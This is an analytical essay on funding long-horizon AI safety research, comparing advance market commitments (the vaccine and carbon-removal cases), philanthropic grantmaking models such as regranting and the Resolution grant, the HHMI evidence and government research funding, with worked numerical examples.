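A binding contract matters because a buyer gains bargaining power once a firm has paid for its research. Suppose research on a vaccine costs $50 million and has a 40% chance of success. The buyer needs 25 million doses, which are worth $10 each and cost $2 each to make. A successful vaccine is then worth $200 million more than it costs to produce, so the research has an expected value of $80 million, which is more than its cost. But by the time the two sides discuss a price, the firm has already spent the $50 million, and any price above $2 is better for it than not selling. If they split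 the difference at $6, the firm earns $100 million over production costs from a success, or $40 million on average. That doesn't cover the research, so a firm that foresees this won't start.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of advance commitments around it. A donor who promises $10 a dose before the research begins lets the firm keep the whole $200 million, but only if the firm believes the promise. If it is 80% sure of payment, and would otherwise earn nothing above its production costs, it expects

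0.40 × 0.80 × $200 million = $64 million,

and the research is worth doing. If it is only 60% sure, it expects $48 million and declines. The dividing line is 62.5%. Distrust also costs an honest donor money, because winning over the doubtful firm would take a promise of about $208 million for the same vaccine.

Delay makes the promise worth even less to the firm. The table compares the expected value of the money if it arrives immediately with its expected value if it arrives five years after the research spending, discounted at 15% a year.

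| Firm's confidence that the donor will pay | Paid at once | Paid after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | $39.8 million |
| 80% | $64 million | $31.8 million |
| 60% | $48 million | $23.9 million |

With a five-year wait, even a firm that is certain of payment would refuse, and the donor would have to promise about $251 million.

A credible commitment can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a donor sets aside $210 million to pay a single supplier $3.50 a dose. With a factory that makes 10 million doses a year, the firm collects all the money in six years. With one three times as large, it collects the same amount in two. The firm has little reason to build the larger factory, since it would be paid sooner but no more. Kremer and colleagues propose tying each firm's share of the fund to the capacity it promises.

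The best design also depends on how far the research has to go. When a product is nearly finished, the main task is to get factories built. When it is still an idea, the funder has to promise enough to pay for discovery, and may know too little to write a good specification. Requiring customers to pay part of the price then protects the funder. For example, if genetic engineering wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, countries would stop buying even an excellent malaria vaccine, and the funder would owe nothing.

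### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus. This bacterium causes pneumonia and meningitis, and was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The World Bank agreed to pay out the money on schedule even if a donor was late, which made the promise more credible. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the programme, review the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

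Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, offered ten-year supply contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. It expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 30 million a year would get 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010. The top-up from the fund averages 75 cents a dose over the 300 million doses in each contract, but the firms received it on their early sales, which helped to pay for production capacity.

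By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and Gavi was distributing enough to immunise more than 50 million children a year. By 2018, coverage in the eligible countries had reached nearly half of all children, above the rate in the rest of the world, even though India had started only in 2017, in five states. The price had fallen to $2.90 by the time of the review, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137.

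Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives and, at the original prices, cost $83 per year of healthy life. Some of this benefit would have come without the commitment. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a forum summary of past commitments, credits this one with speeding up both development and distribution by about five years. But Kremer and colleagues say they don't know whether or when firms would have developed the vaccines anyway.

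The five-year figure comes from a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. In the eligible countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

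This is better evidence than a count of vaccinated children, because Gavi supported both vaccines. But it still compares two different products. The World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination for Africa and Asia only in 2009, three years after the vaccine was introduced elsewhere, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarises outside reviews of the paper, describes the paper's estimates as spreadsheet calculations and calls for robustness checks.

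Critics also argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is more dangerous than offering too much. They calculate that a price of $2 would have been worse if it created more than a 1.5% chance that the firms would refuse, assuming the savings would otherwise buy a year of healthy life for $1,638. But at $150 per healthy year, the donors could have accepted a 25% chance of refusal. Both firms kept supplying at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

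A more serious limitation for long-horizon research is that the vaccines were already far advanced. One for the strains common in rich countries was on sale before the donors made their pledge, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The programme therefore tested whether a promise could get firms to build factories and supply poor countries, which the rotavirus comparison suggests it could, but not whether a promise would get them to begin research with an uncertain outcome. The Serum Institute of India did bring out a third qualifying vaccine in 2019, at a reported $2 a dose, but the institute had also received substantial grants.

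Political pressure may keep pushing funders towards products that are nearly ready. A firm with a product in late trials has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and it can press for a specification that shuts out its rivals. Politicians may not want to spend effort on a vaccine that arrives after the next election. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching distant and close targets together, so that the close ones provide early successes.

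### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, has applied the idea to much less mature technologies. It started in 2022 with a plan to buy about $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030, and $915 million in new funding has raised the total commitment to $1.8 billion (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). Contributors to the new funding include Google and Anthropic, so two leading AI developers already take part in an advance commitment, though not one for AI safety.

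According to Frontier's *Progress* page, by October 2026 the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an average of about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%. More than two thirds of that amount was delivered after November 2025 began, and many contracts have years to run, so it is too early to call the low figure a failure. Frontier warns that some of the remaining tonnes may never be delivered.

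Offtake agreements, under which buyers pay when a supplier delivers, made up $254 million of the $264 million contracted in 2025, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*. Frontier also makes smaller prepurchases, which give young companies money before they deliver. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns organic waste into oil and stores it underground, received a prepurchase in 2024. It had delivered more than half of that order by December 2025, when Frontier (2025) announced a further $44.2 million for 122,000 tonnes by 2030. Starting with a prepurchase helps with the cash problem that keeps small teams out of prize contests, and lets buyers see some deliveries before they promise a large sum.

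Unlike the vaccine programme, Frontier chooses its suppliers. Its staff have examined more than 500 companies, and each deal has its own price. A funder who copied this model would still need experts to pick promising teams, a difficulty that paying for results is supposed to reduce.

Carbon removal has a natural unit, the tonne, but measuring it was hard at first. In 2022 there were no independent registries or measurement rules for permanent removal, and now there are some for every major method. Buyers can evidently begin before a standard is complete if they help build it. Frontier also says the number of companies in the field has grown from about a dozen to hundreds. It can't show how many would have started without its money, since governments and more than 350 other companies have also supported the field.

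Frontier now considers future demand the major question. Hardly anyone needs a tonne of removed carbon for its own sake, and removal on the scale Frontier hopes for would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. So every new deal must have a plausible source of later demand, such as a carbon market or a government purchasing programme. An advance commitment can help a product develop until a law or a market provides the demand, but it can't replace them.

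### What a safety commitment could buy

No funder had publicly launched an advance market commitment for AI safety by early December 2026. In June 2024, a commenter named Gabe suggested one for "AI safety credits" under the forum summary of past commitments. Gabe said a group was thinking about the idea and asked for collaborators, but gave no design or budget. A credit would need a unit comparable to a tonne of carbon, and Gabe didn't propose one.

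*Pulling on AI safety with money* suggests spending a few million dollars to find suitable targets before committing billions. Experts would list outcomes that existing programmes are unlikely to achieve and value each one, perhaps by dividing play money among them. Lawyers and economists would then work out which outcomes a contract could describe. The essay puts the cost of designing the vaccine commitment at one or two million dollars, about 0.1% of the fund. That figure is an AI model's guess, but careful design would be cheap relative to the fund even if it cost several times as much.

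Britain already has an advance commitment for AI, but it pays for performance rather than safety. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million for new chips that run AI models, up from the £100 million reported in UKTN's *Government AI reforms launched backed by millions in investment* (2025). The chips must outperform the best existing hardware. Speed is much simpler to buy this way than safety, because it is easy to specify and customers want it. The same plan includes £18 million for hardware security research, paid as ordinary research funding.

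A British competition that opened in August 2026 comes closer to buying a safety product. It seeks technology for testing the security of AI agents and is part of a scheme described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The scheme pays companies, sometimes in advance, to develop demonstrations, but it doesn't promise to buy a set quantity of whatever works.

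The obvious buyers of an audit or monitoring tool are the developers, and there are few of them. The Center for Global Development (CGD) lists a small number of large buyers among the reasons inventors fail to recover their costs. A developer can also threaten to build its own version, as Anthropic did with its automated tests of misuse classifiers. An outside company therefore faces a hold-up problem, which an advance commitment could solve.

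A country that contributes to the price of a vaccine wants it to work, but an AI developer might prefer an audit tool that finds few faults. The developer's willingness to pay would then be a poor test of whether the tool was worth buying. A donor could instead top up purchases by auditors or by customers who would suffer from a failure. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues for a market in independent assurance of military AI, which could supply one such buyer. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a proposal presented to Minnesota legislators, would have states authorise independent bodies to certify AI companies. Those bodies would need tools, but certification would be voluntary, so their demand could disappear if companies stopped applying.

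A funder could set the standard as it would for a prize, by requiring a tool to find planted faults without exceeding a limit on false alarms. The standard would go out of date as models improved, so payments should depend on regular tests with new faults. These tests protect the funder but reduce the firm's expected payments. Suppose the funder offers $10 million a year for up to four years, and a tool that passes one year has an 80% chance of passing the next. Once the tool has passed its first test, the firm can expect $29.5 million in total rather than $40 million. To bring the expected total back to $40 million, the funder would have to offer about $13.6 million a year.

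Even with a good standard, the vaccine evidence applies only partly to AI safety research. The vaccine commitment succeeded most clearly in getting firms to expand production, which is a much smaller problem for software because copying it costs almost nothing.

**Secure hardware.** Production capacity matters much more for devices that protect AI chips or verify how data centres use them. The buyers could be data-centre owners, chip companies or governments. Delaney's suggested promise to buy devices that block training would support a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to install them in existing data centres.

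A device's price and how much it slows the chips are straightforward to specify. Resistance to tampering is harder, because a data centre's owner may be the one trying to defeat the device. In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government still asks how to evaluate and compare secure systems. IFP reports that barely 50 people work on technical verification worldwide, and that most of the promising methods have no working prototype. It recommends grants, shared test equipment and a pilot data centre as well as prizes. A large purchase commitment makes more sense after some of that work, when funders know what a good device can do.

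Lasting demand would probably have to come from governments. If countries agreed to limit AI training and had to check on one another, they would need the devices for as long as the agreement held. Without an agreement, a stockpile could be useless, so buyers should have to pay part of the price. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes letting American chip companies sell to more countries if their chips have built-in security features. This would create another source of demand, because the companies would have a reason to keep making secure chips after a donor's money ran out.

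Developers would certainly want a general method of aligning very capable systems, and demand for it would last, but they might not buy it from anyone. A published method is free to use, and a developer that discovers one can apply it to its own models without negotiating with a customer, so hold-up isn't what discourages the research. A donor could pay for each model trained with the method, but only after someone had established that it worked.

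That is a much harder test than a vaccine trial, because the method has to work on systems more capable than any available for testing. A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* objected that many alignment problems have no robust measure of success. Its author suggested formal verification as a better target, including new models built to make useful properties provable. A contract could specify such a proof if the funder could choose the right statement to prove.

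The promise would also have to be very large. Suppose a firm could spend $50 million now on a method with a 10% chance of success, and the donor would pay in ten years if it worked. If the firm is 60% sure the donor would keep the promise and discounts at 15% a year, the donor must promise about $3.4 billion, nearly twice what outside funders expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. For a donor who will keep the promise and discounts at 3%, the expected cost today is about $250 million. Paying for the research directly would cost a fifth as much, provided the donor could find a team worth backing.

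## Philanthropy

A donor who pays for research directly, instead of promising to buy the result, has to choose whom to fund but can support work that no customer will ever buy. A donor who counts the benefits to everyone and is as patient as society would fund the project that the firm in the worked example turned down.

Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes Reich, a political scientist, who defends foundations by arguing that they can take risks over longer periods than companies or elected officials can. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, a reply to Reich, agrees that foundations can support long experiments but warns against institutions that escape accountability. A foundation can keep choosing bad projects for as long as its donors are willing, even if the same choices would eventually bankrupt a company.

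Donors can also pay for something they didn't intend. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. A reader of one of Coefficient's recent job advertisements called that grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight. OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere, in which case the grant did less harm than the critic fears and also achieved less of what the donor wanted.

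Even a donation to a good project may add less than its full amount if someone else would have funded the project. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a project that had a 70% chance of getting the same sum elsewhere. On average, the project gains only $30,000. The other $70,000 still does some good if the second funder spends the money it saved on something nearly as useful, but not if it leaves the money in the bank. Donors who worry about this wait for one another to pay, which Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls "funder chicken".

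### Ways of choosing grants

Coefficient Giving employs full-time investigators who assess proposals. They also decide what organisations the field lacks and look for people to found them, which *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls active grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

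Investigating a grant reduces a funder's uncertainty only when there is something to find out. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that many of its most important grantees did not look important at first. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by people connected to a Stanford student group. The project, whose first class had five fellows, became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and a funder naturally emphasizes its successes in such a letter. Coefficient protects itself against its own mistakes mainly by spreading its money over many approaches.

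The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) leaves more room for disagreement than a committee that averages its members' scores. Its evaluators separately state how much they would value each extra dollar for each applicant, and software combines their answers with the donors' preferences. Suppose three evaluators score one project 10, 0 and 0, and another 4, 4 and 4. The committee would choose the second project, but SFF's method can fund the first because one evaluator values it highly, which suits research that most experts underrate.

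It also gives a harmful project more chances to find a supporter. The table assumes that each evaluator independently has a 60% chance of backing a good project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one.

| Who has to say yes | Good project gets funded | Harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 3% |

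A funder should accept the middle row if most bad grants only waste money, but the last row may be better if a bad grant could speed up dangerous capabilities.

SFF had this problem in 2026. Its main round had twelve evaluators and ended with recommendations for 115 grants totalling $63.1 million, although the organisers had expected $14 million to $28 million. But the company that runs the process did not forward some of the grants that evaluators wanted. According to Manifund, the company's chief executive acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators. The company has since asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

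Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a similar method with shorter applications. It named fifteen evaluators and expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, though by 1 November it had not published a list of grants. It hopes to hold a round every month. For projects that can't wait, it lets selected people make grants immediately and repays them from the next round. About 40 people do this for SFF, with a combined budget of about $20 million.

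Manifund gives individuals their own grantmaking budgets, an arrangement called regranting that it credits the FTX Future Fund with pioneering in 2022. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $150,000 each. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams and more than $1 billion to commit in 2026, or about $23 million per person. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible because a researcher may know of one or two excellent projects that no foundation has heard of, but it is a weaker argument for giving the same researcher $5 million.

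Knowing the applicants well can also bias a regrantor. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, describes a $250,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, to a publication that the center was starting. Richardson thought that the money was reasonably spent but that a donor who wanted to support the center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the example because the publication was only weeks old.

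When evaluators can't tell which of several sound proposals is best, a funder can choose by lottery. Between 2013 and 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation selected some research projects by jury and others by lottery, all from proposals that had already passed a scientific check. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups did equally well on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. Those measures could easily miss a rare breakthrough. For small safety grants, though, a lottery would save experts' time, provided somebody removed the harmful proposals first.

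### From Timaeus to Resolution

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a six-month project, which became the research group Timaeus. The group uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It looks in particular for sudden changes, like water freezing, after which a network works differently. Recognising these changes might help researchers tell when a model acquires a dangerous tendency.

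The largest contribution came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about him that a stranger reading the proposal would not. The regrantors were paying to find out whether the idea deserved more work, so a clear negative answer would also have been useful.

SFF added $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Hoogland says the first money let the group start months earlier and made other funders more confident. Richardson thinks the later money would probably have come anyway. If so, Timaeus would have existed without the regrant, which gave it a few extra months of research and some credibility.

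In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that soon received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund uses the merger to estimate what its early grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the new money and divides by everything the group raised in 2023:

0.20 × $160 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.

At that rate, the original $143,200 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total. But early investors own a smaller share of a company each time it sells new shares. If new investors had bought 20% of Timaeus in each of the three following years, the return would have been about 27 times the original investment (53 × 0.8³). The stake would have been worth $3.9 million, which would not have repaid the whole programme.

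A more serious problem is that the calculation measures success by how much another funder later gave. If Coefficient gave Resolution too much, the first grant would look more successful. One of Manifund's readers proposed that a large funder repay any small donor who had backed a project first, which raises the same problem. Small donors would have a good reason to move quickly, but also to choose projects they expected Coefficient to like.

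Resolution was originally called Sequent. Its chief founder is Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal for debate and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Two other founders came from the institute's alignment team and four from Timaeus. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue in *Sequent* that developers' experiments are unlikely to provide confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. They plan several lines of theory and experiment. Any of these might provide that confidence, but all of them could fail.

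Coefficient's grant has a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution says that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and that Coefficient is its only funder for now. The full $160 million is slightly more than Coefficient gave to technical safety in all of 2025, when it spent $157 million across more than 200 grants.

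The condition limits what Coefficient pays if Resolution can't grow. If there is a 60% chance that Resolution will qualify for all of the extra money and a 40% chance that it will get none, the expected cost is $139 million. But the extra money depends on growth rather than discoveries, so Resolution could hire everyone it wanted and collect the full $160 million without proving anything useful. Tying the money to a discovery would have required Coefficient to specify one in advance, which is also what makes prizes and advance commitments difficult.

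The hiring condition will provide early evidence on whether long-horizon research lacks money or people. Resolution offers much higher pay than nonprofits and universities usually do, though it can't match the shares that developers give their staff. If it still can't find enough researchers, more money for similar groups would probably do little. If it hires mainly from other safety groups, the field may gain less than Resolution does. All seven founders already worked on alignment, so the grant adds research only if they now work faster, attract newcomers or are replaced at their old jobs.

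Resolution also plans to use AI for much of its theoretical work, and asked for computing power to run it. This will test the argument that theory takes less time than it used to. There may be little time to find out, since Reed reports that Irving expects superintelligence in about two to three years. If the base grant had to last three years, Resolution could spend $36 million a year, enough for 36 employees at $1 million each per year, including computing.

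The grant has no results yet, and even a very good result would be hard to value. At the value Jones uses for American lives, the grant would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 16 million, a change too small for anyone to detect. Coefficient will have to judge by more immediate signs, such as a proof that debate works even with imperfect play, or a prediction about an oversight method that comes true for the next generation of models.

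### Evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

There is better evidence from biology on how to fund uncertain research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder. HHMI appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was usually lenient at the first review. Scientists with government grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles, promised particular results, and found it hard to renew a grant after a failure.

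HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, who would probably do well under any system. The researchers therefore compared 73 investigators, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance that HHMI would have appointed him or her, and gave more weight to those in the comparison group who looked most like HHMI's choices. They then compared how much each group's output changed:

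effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

Subtracting the earlier output removes any lasting difference in talent between the groups. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affected both groups, such as scientists publishing more as their laboratories grow.

HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages. More successes and more failures would be expected if the investigators were taking larger risks, and the subjects of their papers also changed more.

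HHMI's committee may have chosen some scientists for promise that their records did not yet show, such as exciting unpublished results. Those scientists would have improved without HHMI, and the study's estimate of the funding's effect would wrongly include their improvement. HHMI also provided generous money, prestige and expert feedback along with the freedom, and the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that average scientists would use the same freedom equally well.

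Longer grants alone probably don't explain the result, though HHMI has since extended its terms from five years to seven. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants, with terms varied at random, would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure, and the effects were small. A safety researcher whose salary depends on the next grant is more like the professors without tenure, so a long grant may encourage risk-taking only if it comes with a secure job.

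The HHMI results support giving capable safety researchers freedom to change their plans, as long as the funder accepts more failures. They are less informative about whether to give one organisation $160 million. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that the best paper by a researcher with twice the average funding would be expected to get 58% more citations than the best paper by a researcher with average funding, but 14% fewer than the best paper from a random pair of researchers with half as much money each. Two small grants also produced 20% more high-impact papers than one large grant.

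Those were grants to individual academics, who don't need the shared computing power or close teamwork that Resolution wants. Even so, the comparison shows how much a funder can give up by concentrating its money when nobody knows who will succeed. With $160 million, Coefficient could have made more than 1,100 grants the size of the first one to Timaeus, if it had enough people to choose them.

### Too few grantmakers

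In May 2026, Coefficient Giving said that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that when it hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A donor who can find good projects without help is therefore more valuable to Coefficient than one who only adds money.

The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, found this puzzling. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two finding such opportunities. Alexander argued that if they do it well, Coefficient should be able to as well, and that if the task is too hard for them, SFF may be doing harm.

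Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the advertisement, replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants other donors, because extra money would do less good than Coefficient requires, or because nobody has time to review it. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and starting organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

Only some of these reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more of them would not help an organisation that wants independence from Coefficient, or one that falls below its standard. In an earlier exchange, Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. To ease both shortages, new grantmakers would have to be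 able to recruit founders, not just read applications.

### Dependence on a few fortunes

Coefficient's share of the known outside funding fell from about 79% in 2024 to 54% in the forecasts for 2026, though the 2024 figures omit some smaller donors. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons. These separate grant processes give researchers several chances to persuade someone to fund them, but don't protect them if Moskovitz loses money or becomes less interested.

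Coefficient is trying to bring in other donors, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million of their money across all its causes. Smaller funders are especially important to groups that can't accept money from Coefficient. Adam Gleave, a Manifund regrantor, gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses how developers manage risk, partly because SaferAI could not take Coefficient's money.

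The collapse of FTX in November 2022 showed how suddenly a large donor can disappear. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had promised. Some recipients also had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to repay $26.8 million to the bankruptcy estate. The fund had let many people choose grants through regranting, but all their budgets came from the same company.

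A donor can also lose money without any scandal. In 2022 Open Philanthropy raised the standard for its grants by about 50%, largely because its assets had fallen. Some projects that would have qualified in January no longer did in December, although they were just as good.

Much of the new money will probably come from AI companies, which makes this risk harder to spread. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This has an advantage, because donors would have more to give when AI is advancing quickly and safety research is most urgent. But a price war could make AI shares fall while the models kept improving, and safety groups would then lose funding just as their work became more urgent. To get through two years of halved grants without cutting spending, a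 group would need savings equal to a year's budget.

Donors with AI shares also have a financial interest in what safety researchers find. Evidence that a popular model was dangerous, or support for costly regulation, could reduce the value of those shares. Astralis Foundation avoids part of this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

In October 2026 Coefficient described a different approach, in which it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, invest in some AI and biosecurity companies but by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, Coefficient wants its policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in companies those policies would affect. The charity says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

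That removes the direct profit, though Coefficient still has some reason to want shares held by a charity it supports to rise. Personal connections also remain. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Such ties are a good reason for other funders to pay for research on Anthropic, even though the ties don't show that Coefficient favours the company.

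The OpenAI Foundation is harder to assess. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience programme, and safety researchers have no way to apply for money. By late September 2026 the foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Until it publishes the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June, outsiders can't tell how much of the money pays for long-horizon research, or whether any goes to people who criticise OpenAI. Coefficient is also slow to update its records. Its public database still lacked the Resolution grant on 1 November, although both organisations had announced it.

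Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could bring in many more donors, but probably not at once, because companies commonly stop employees from selling most of their shares for several months after a listing. Manifund wants some of Anthropic's employees to become regrantors with their own money. It says that AI developers' staff have been among its best regrantors, and Hubinger's grant to Timaeus supports this. Such staff know which problems their employers neglect, but may be reluctant to fund their employers' critics.

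Coefficient says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Even $10 billion over five years would be $2 billion a year. At Coefficient's present rate of $23 million a year per grantmaker, spending that much would take about 86 people, twice as many as Coefficient now has on its AI teams.

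## Government funding

Like philanthropists, governments can pay for research that no customer will buy. They can also tax the people who benefit from it, which stops free-riding within a country but not between countries. Governments also have far more money than philanthropists. The US National Institutes of Health alone spends more than $40 billion a year, over twenty times what the known outside funders expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

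Taxes discourage some useful work and investment, so raising $1 can cost the economy more than $1. If raising $1 costs $1.30, the $10 million project in the worked example would cost society $13 million and still be worth $44.6 million.

### Who chooses the research

Governments award much of their research money through peer review. At the NIH, committees of specialists score grant applications, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores until its money runs out. It asks grantees for regular reports but rarely stops a project early.

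Grant reviewers can recognise promising work to some extent. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar records. But reviewers may also mark down unfamiliar ideas. When Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned specialists to medical research proposals, they gave lower scores to the most novel ones.

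The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet, relies on individual programme managers rather than committees. A manager joins for a few years, designs a programme around a technical goal and picks the teams, sometimes against reviewers' advice. The manager then sets milestones and can cut funding to teams that miss them. People call this the ARPA model, after the agency's original name. The model lets one person back an idea that a committee would reject, but a manager with poor judgement can waste a whole programme.

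A government can also hire researchers itself. The directors of a government laboratory assign the work and can change it within days, without holding a new competition. A laboratory can also handle secrets. A developer that lets a small government team test an unreleased model would probably not give sixty universities the same access. The UK AI Security Institute works this way. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models.

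### Why a general tax credit can't favour safety

A research tax credit refunds part of what companies spend on research and lets them choose the projects. Credits increase research. In 2008 Britain raised the company size limit for a more generous credit. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that companies just under the new limit then did more research, and patented more, than companies just over it.

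A general research tax credit lowers the cost of capabilities research and safety research by the same percentage. If a developer spends $100 million on research, 6% of it on safety, and a 20% credit leads it to do 20% more of each kind, it adds $18.8 million of capabilities research and $1.2 million of safety research.

| | Without the credit | With the credit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | $94 million | $112.8 million | $18.8 million |
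| Safety research | $6 million | $7.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost to the government | $0 | $24 million | $24 million |

The government pays $20 for each extra dollar of safety research, and most of its money goes to capabilities research. Safety's share remains 6%, but it falls if capabilities research responds more strongly to the funding than safety research does.

The credit is also too small to get firms to fund the projects that markets neglect most. In the worked example, it would cut the project's cost from $10 million to $8 million. A patient firm that expected to keep $8.9 million of the value would now go ahead, but the impatient firm, which values the project at $3 million, would still decline.

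A tax credit for safety research alone would avoid this problem if tax officials could tell which research qualified. But companies claiming it would argue for the broadest definition of safety, and a strict definition would exclude work like the original research on human feedback. Credits also do little for universities and charities, which usually pay no tax on their research.

### What public research money has produced

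The effect of public funding is hard to measure because governments tend to fund promising fields that companies would enter anyway. "Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) addresses this problem by using a quirk of NIH rules.

The NIH ranks each application against others that the same committee has reviewed. If two diabetes proposals are equally good but one goes to a committee with weaker applications, that one can rank higher and get funded while the other doesn't. Differences like this gave some areas of research more money than others by luck. Researchers then traced the grants to scientific papers, and the papers to company patents that cited them.

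An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by drug and biotechnology companies, so the grants did not merely replace research that companies would have done. More than half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A safety funder that looked for results only in the field it funded could therefore miss many of them.

In "Financing Innovation" (2017), Sabrina Howell studied grants to small energy companies. Officials at the US Department of Energy ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many won. Companies just above the cut-off should have been much like those just below it, so later differences between them probably came from the grant. A first award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also raised the number of patents, weighted by citations,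 by at least 30%. A second award of about $1 million did much less.

Howell concluded that the first grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which let companies and investors find out whether a technology was any good. A startup that sells tests for AI agents might benefit in the same way. A group that proves theorems about debate has no prototype to show investors, so in its case the study mainly supports making several small grants before a large one.

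The benefits also reach companies that don't win grants. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) estimated that for every patent that recipients of these energy grants produced, others produced three more by building on the recipients' work.

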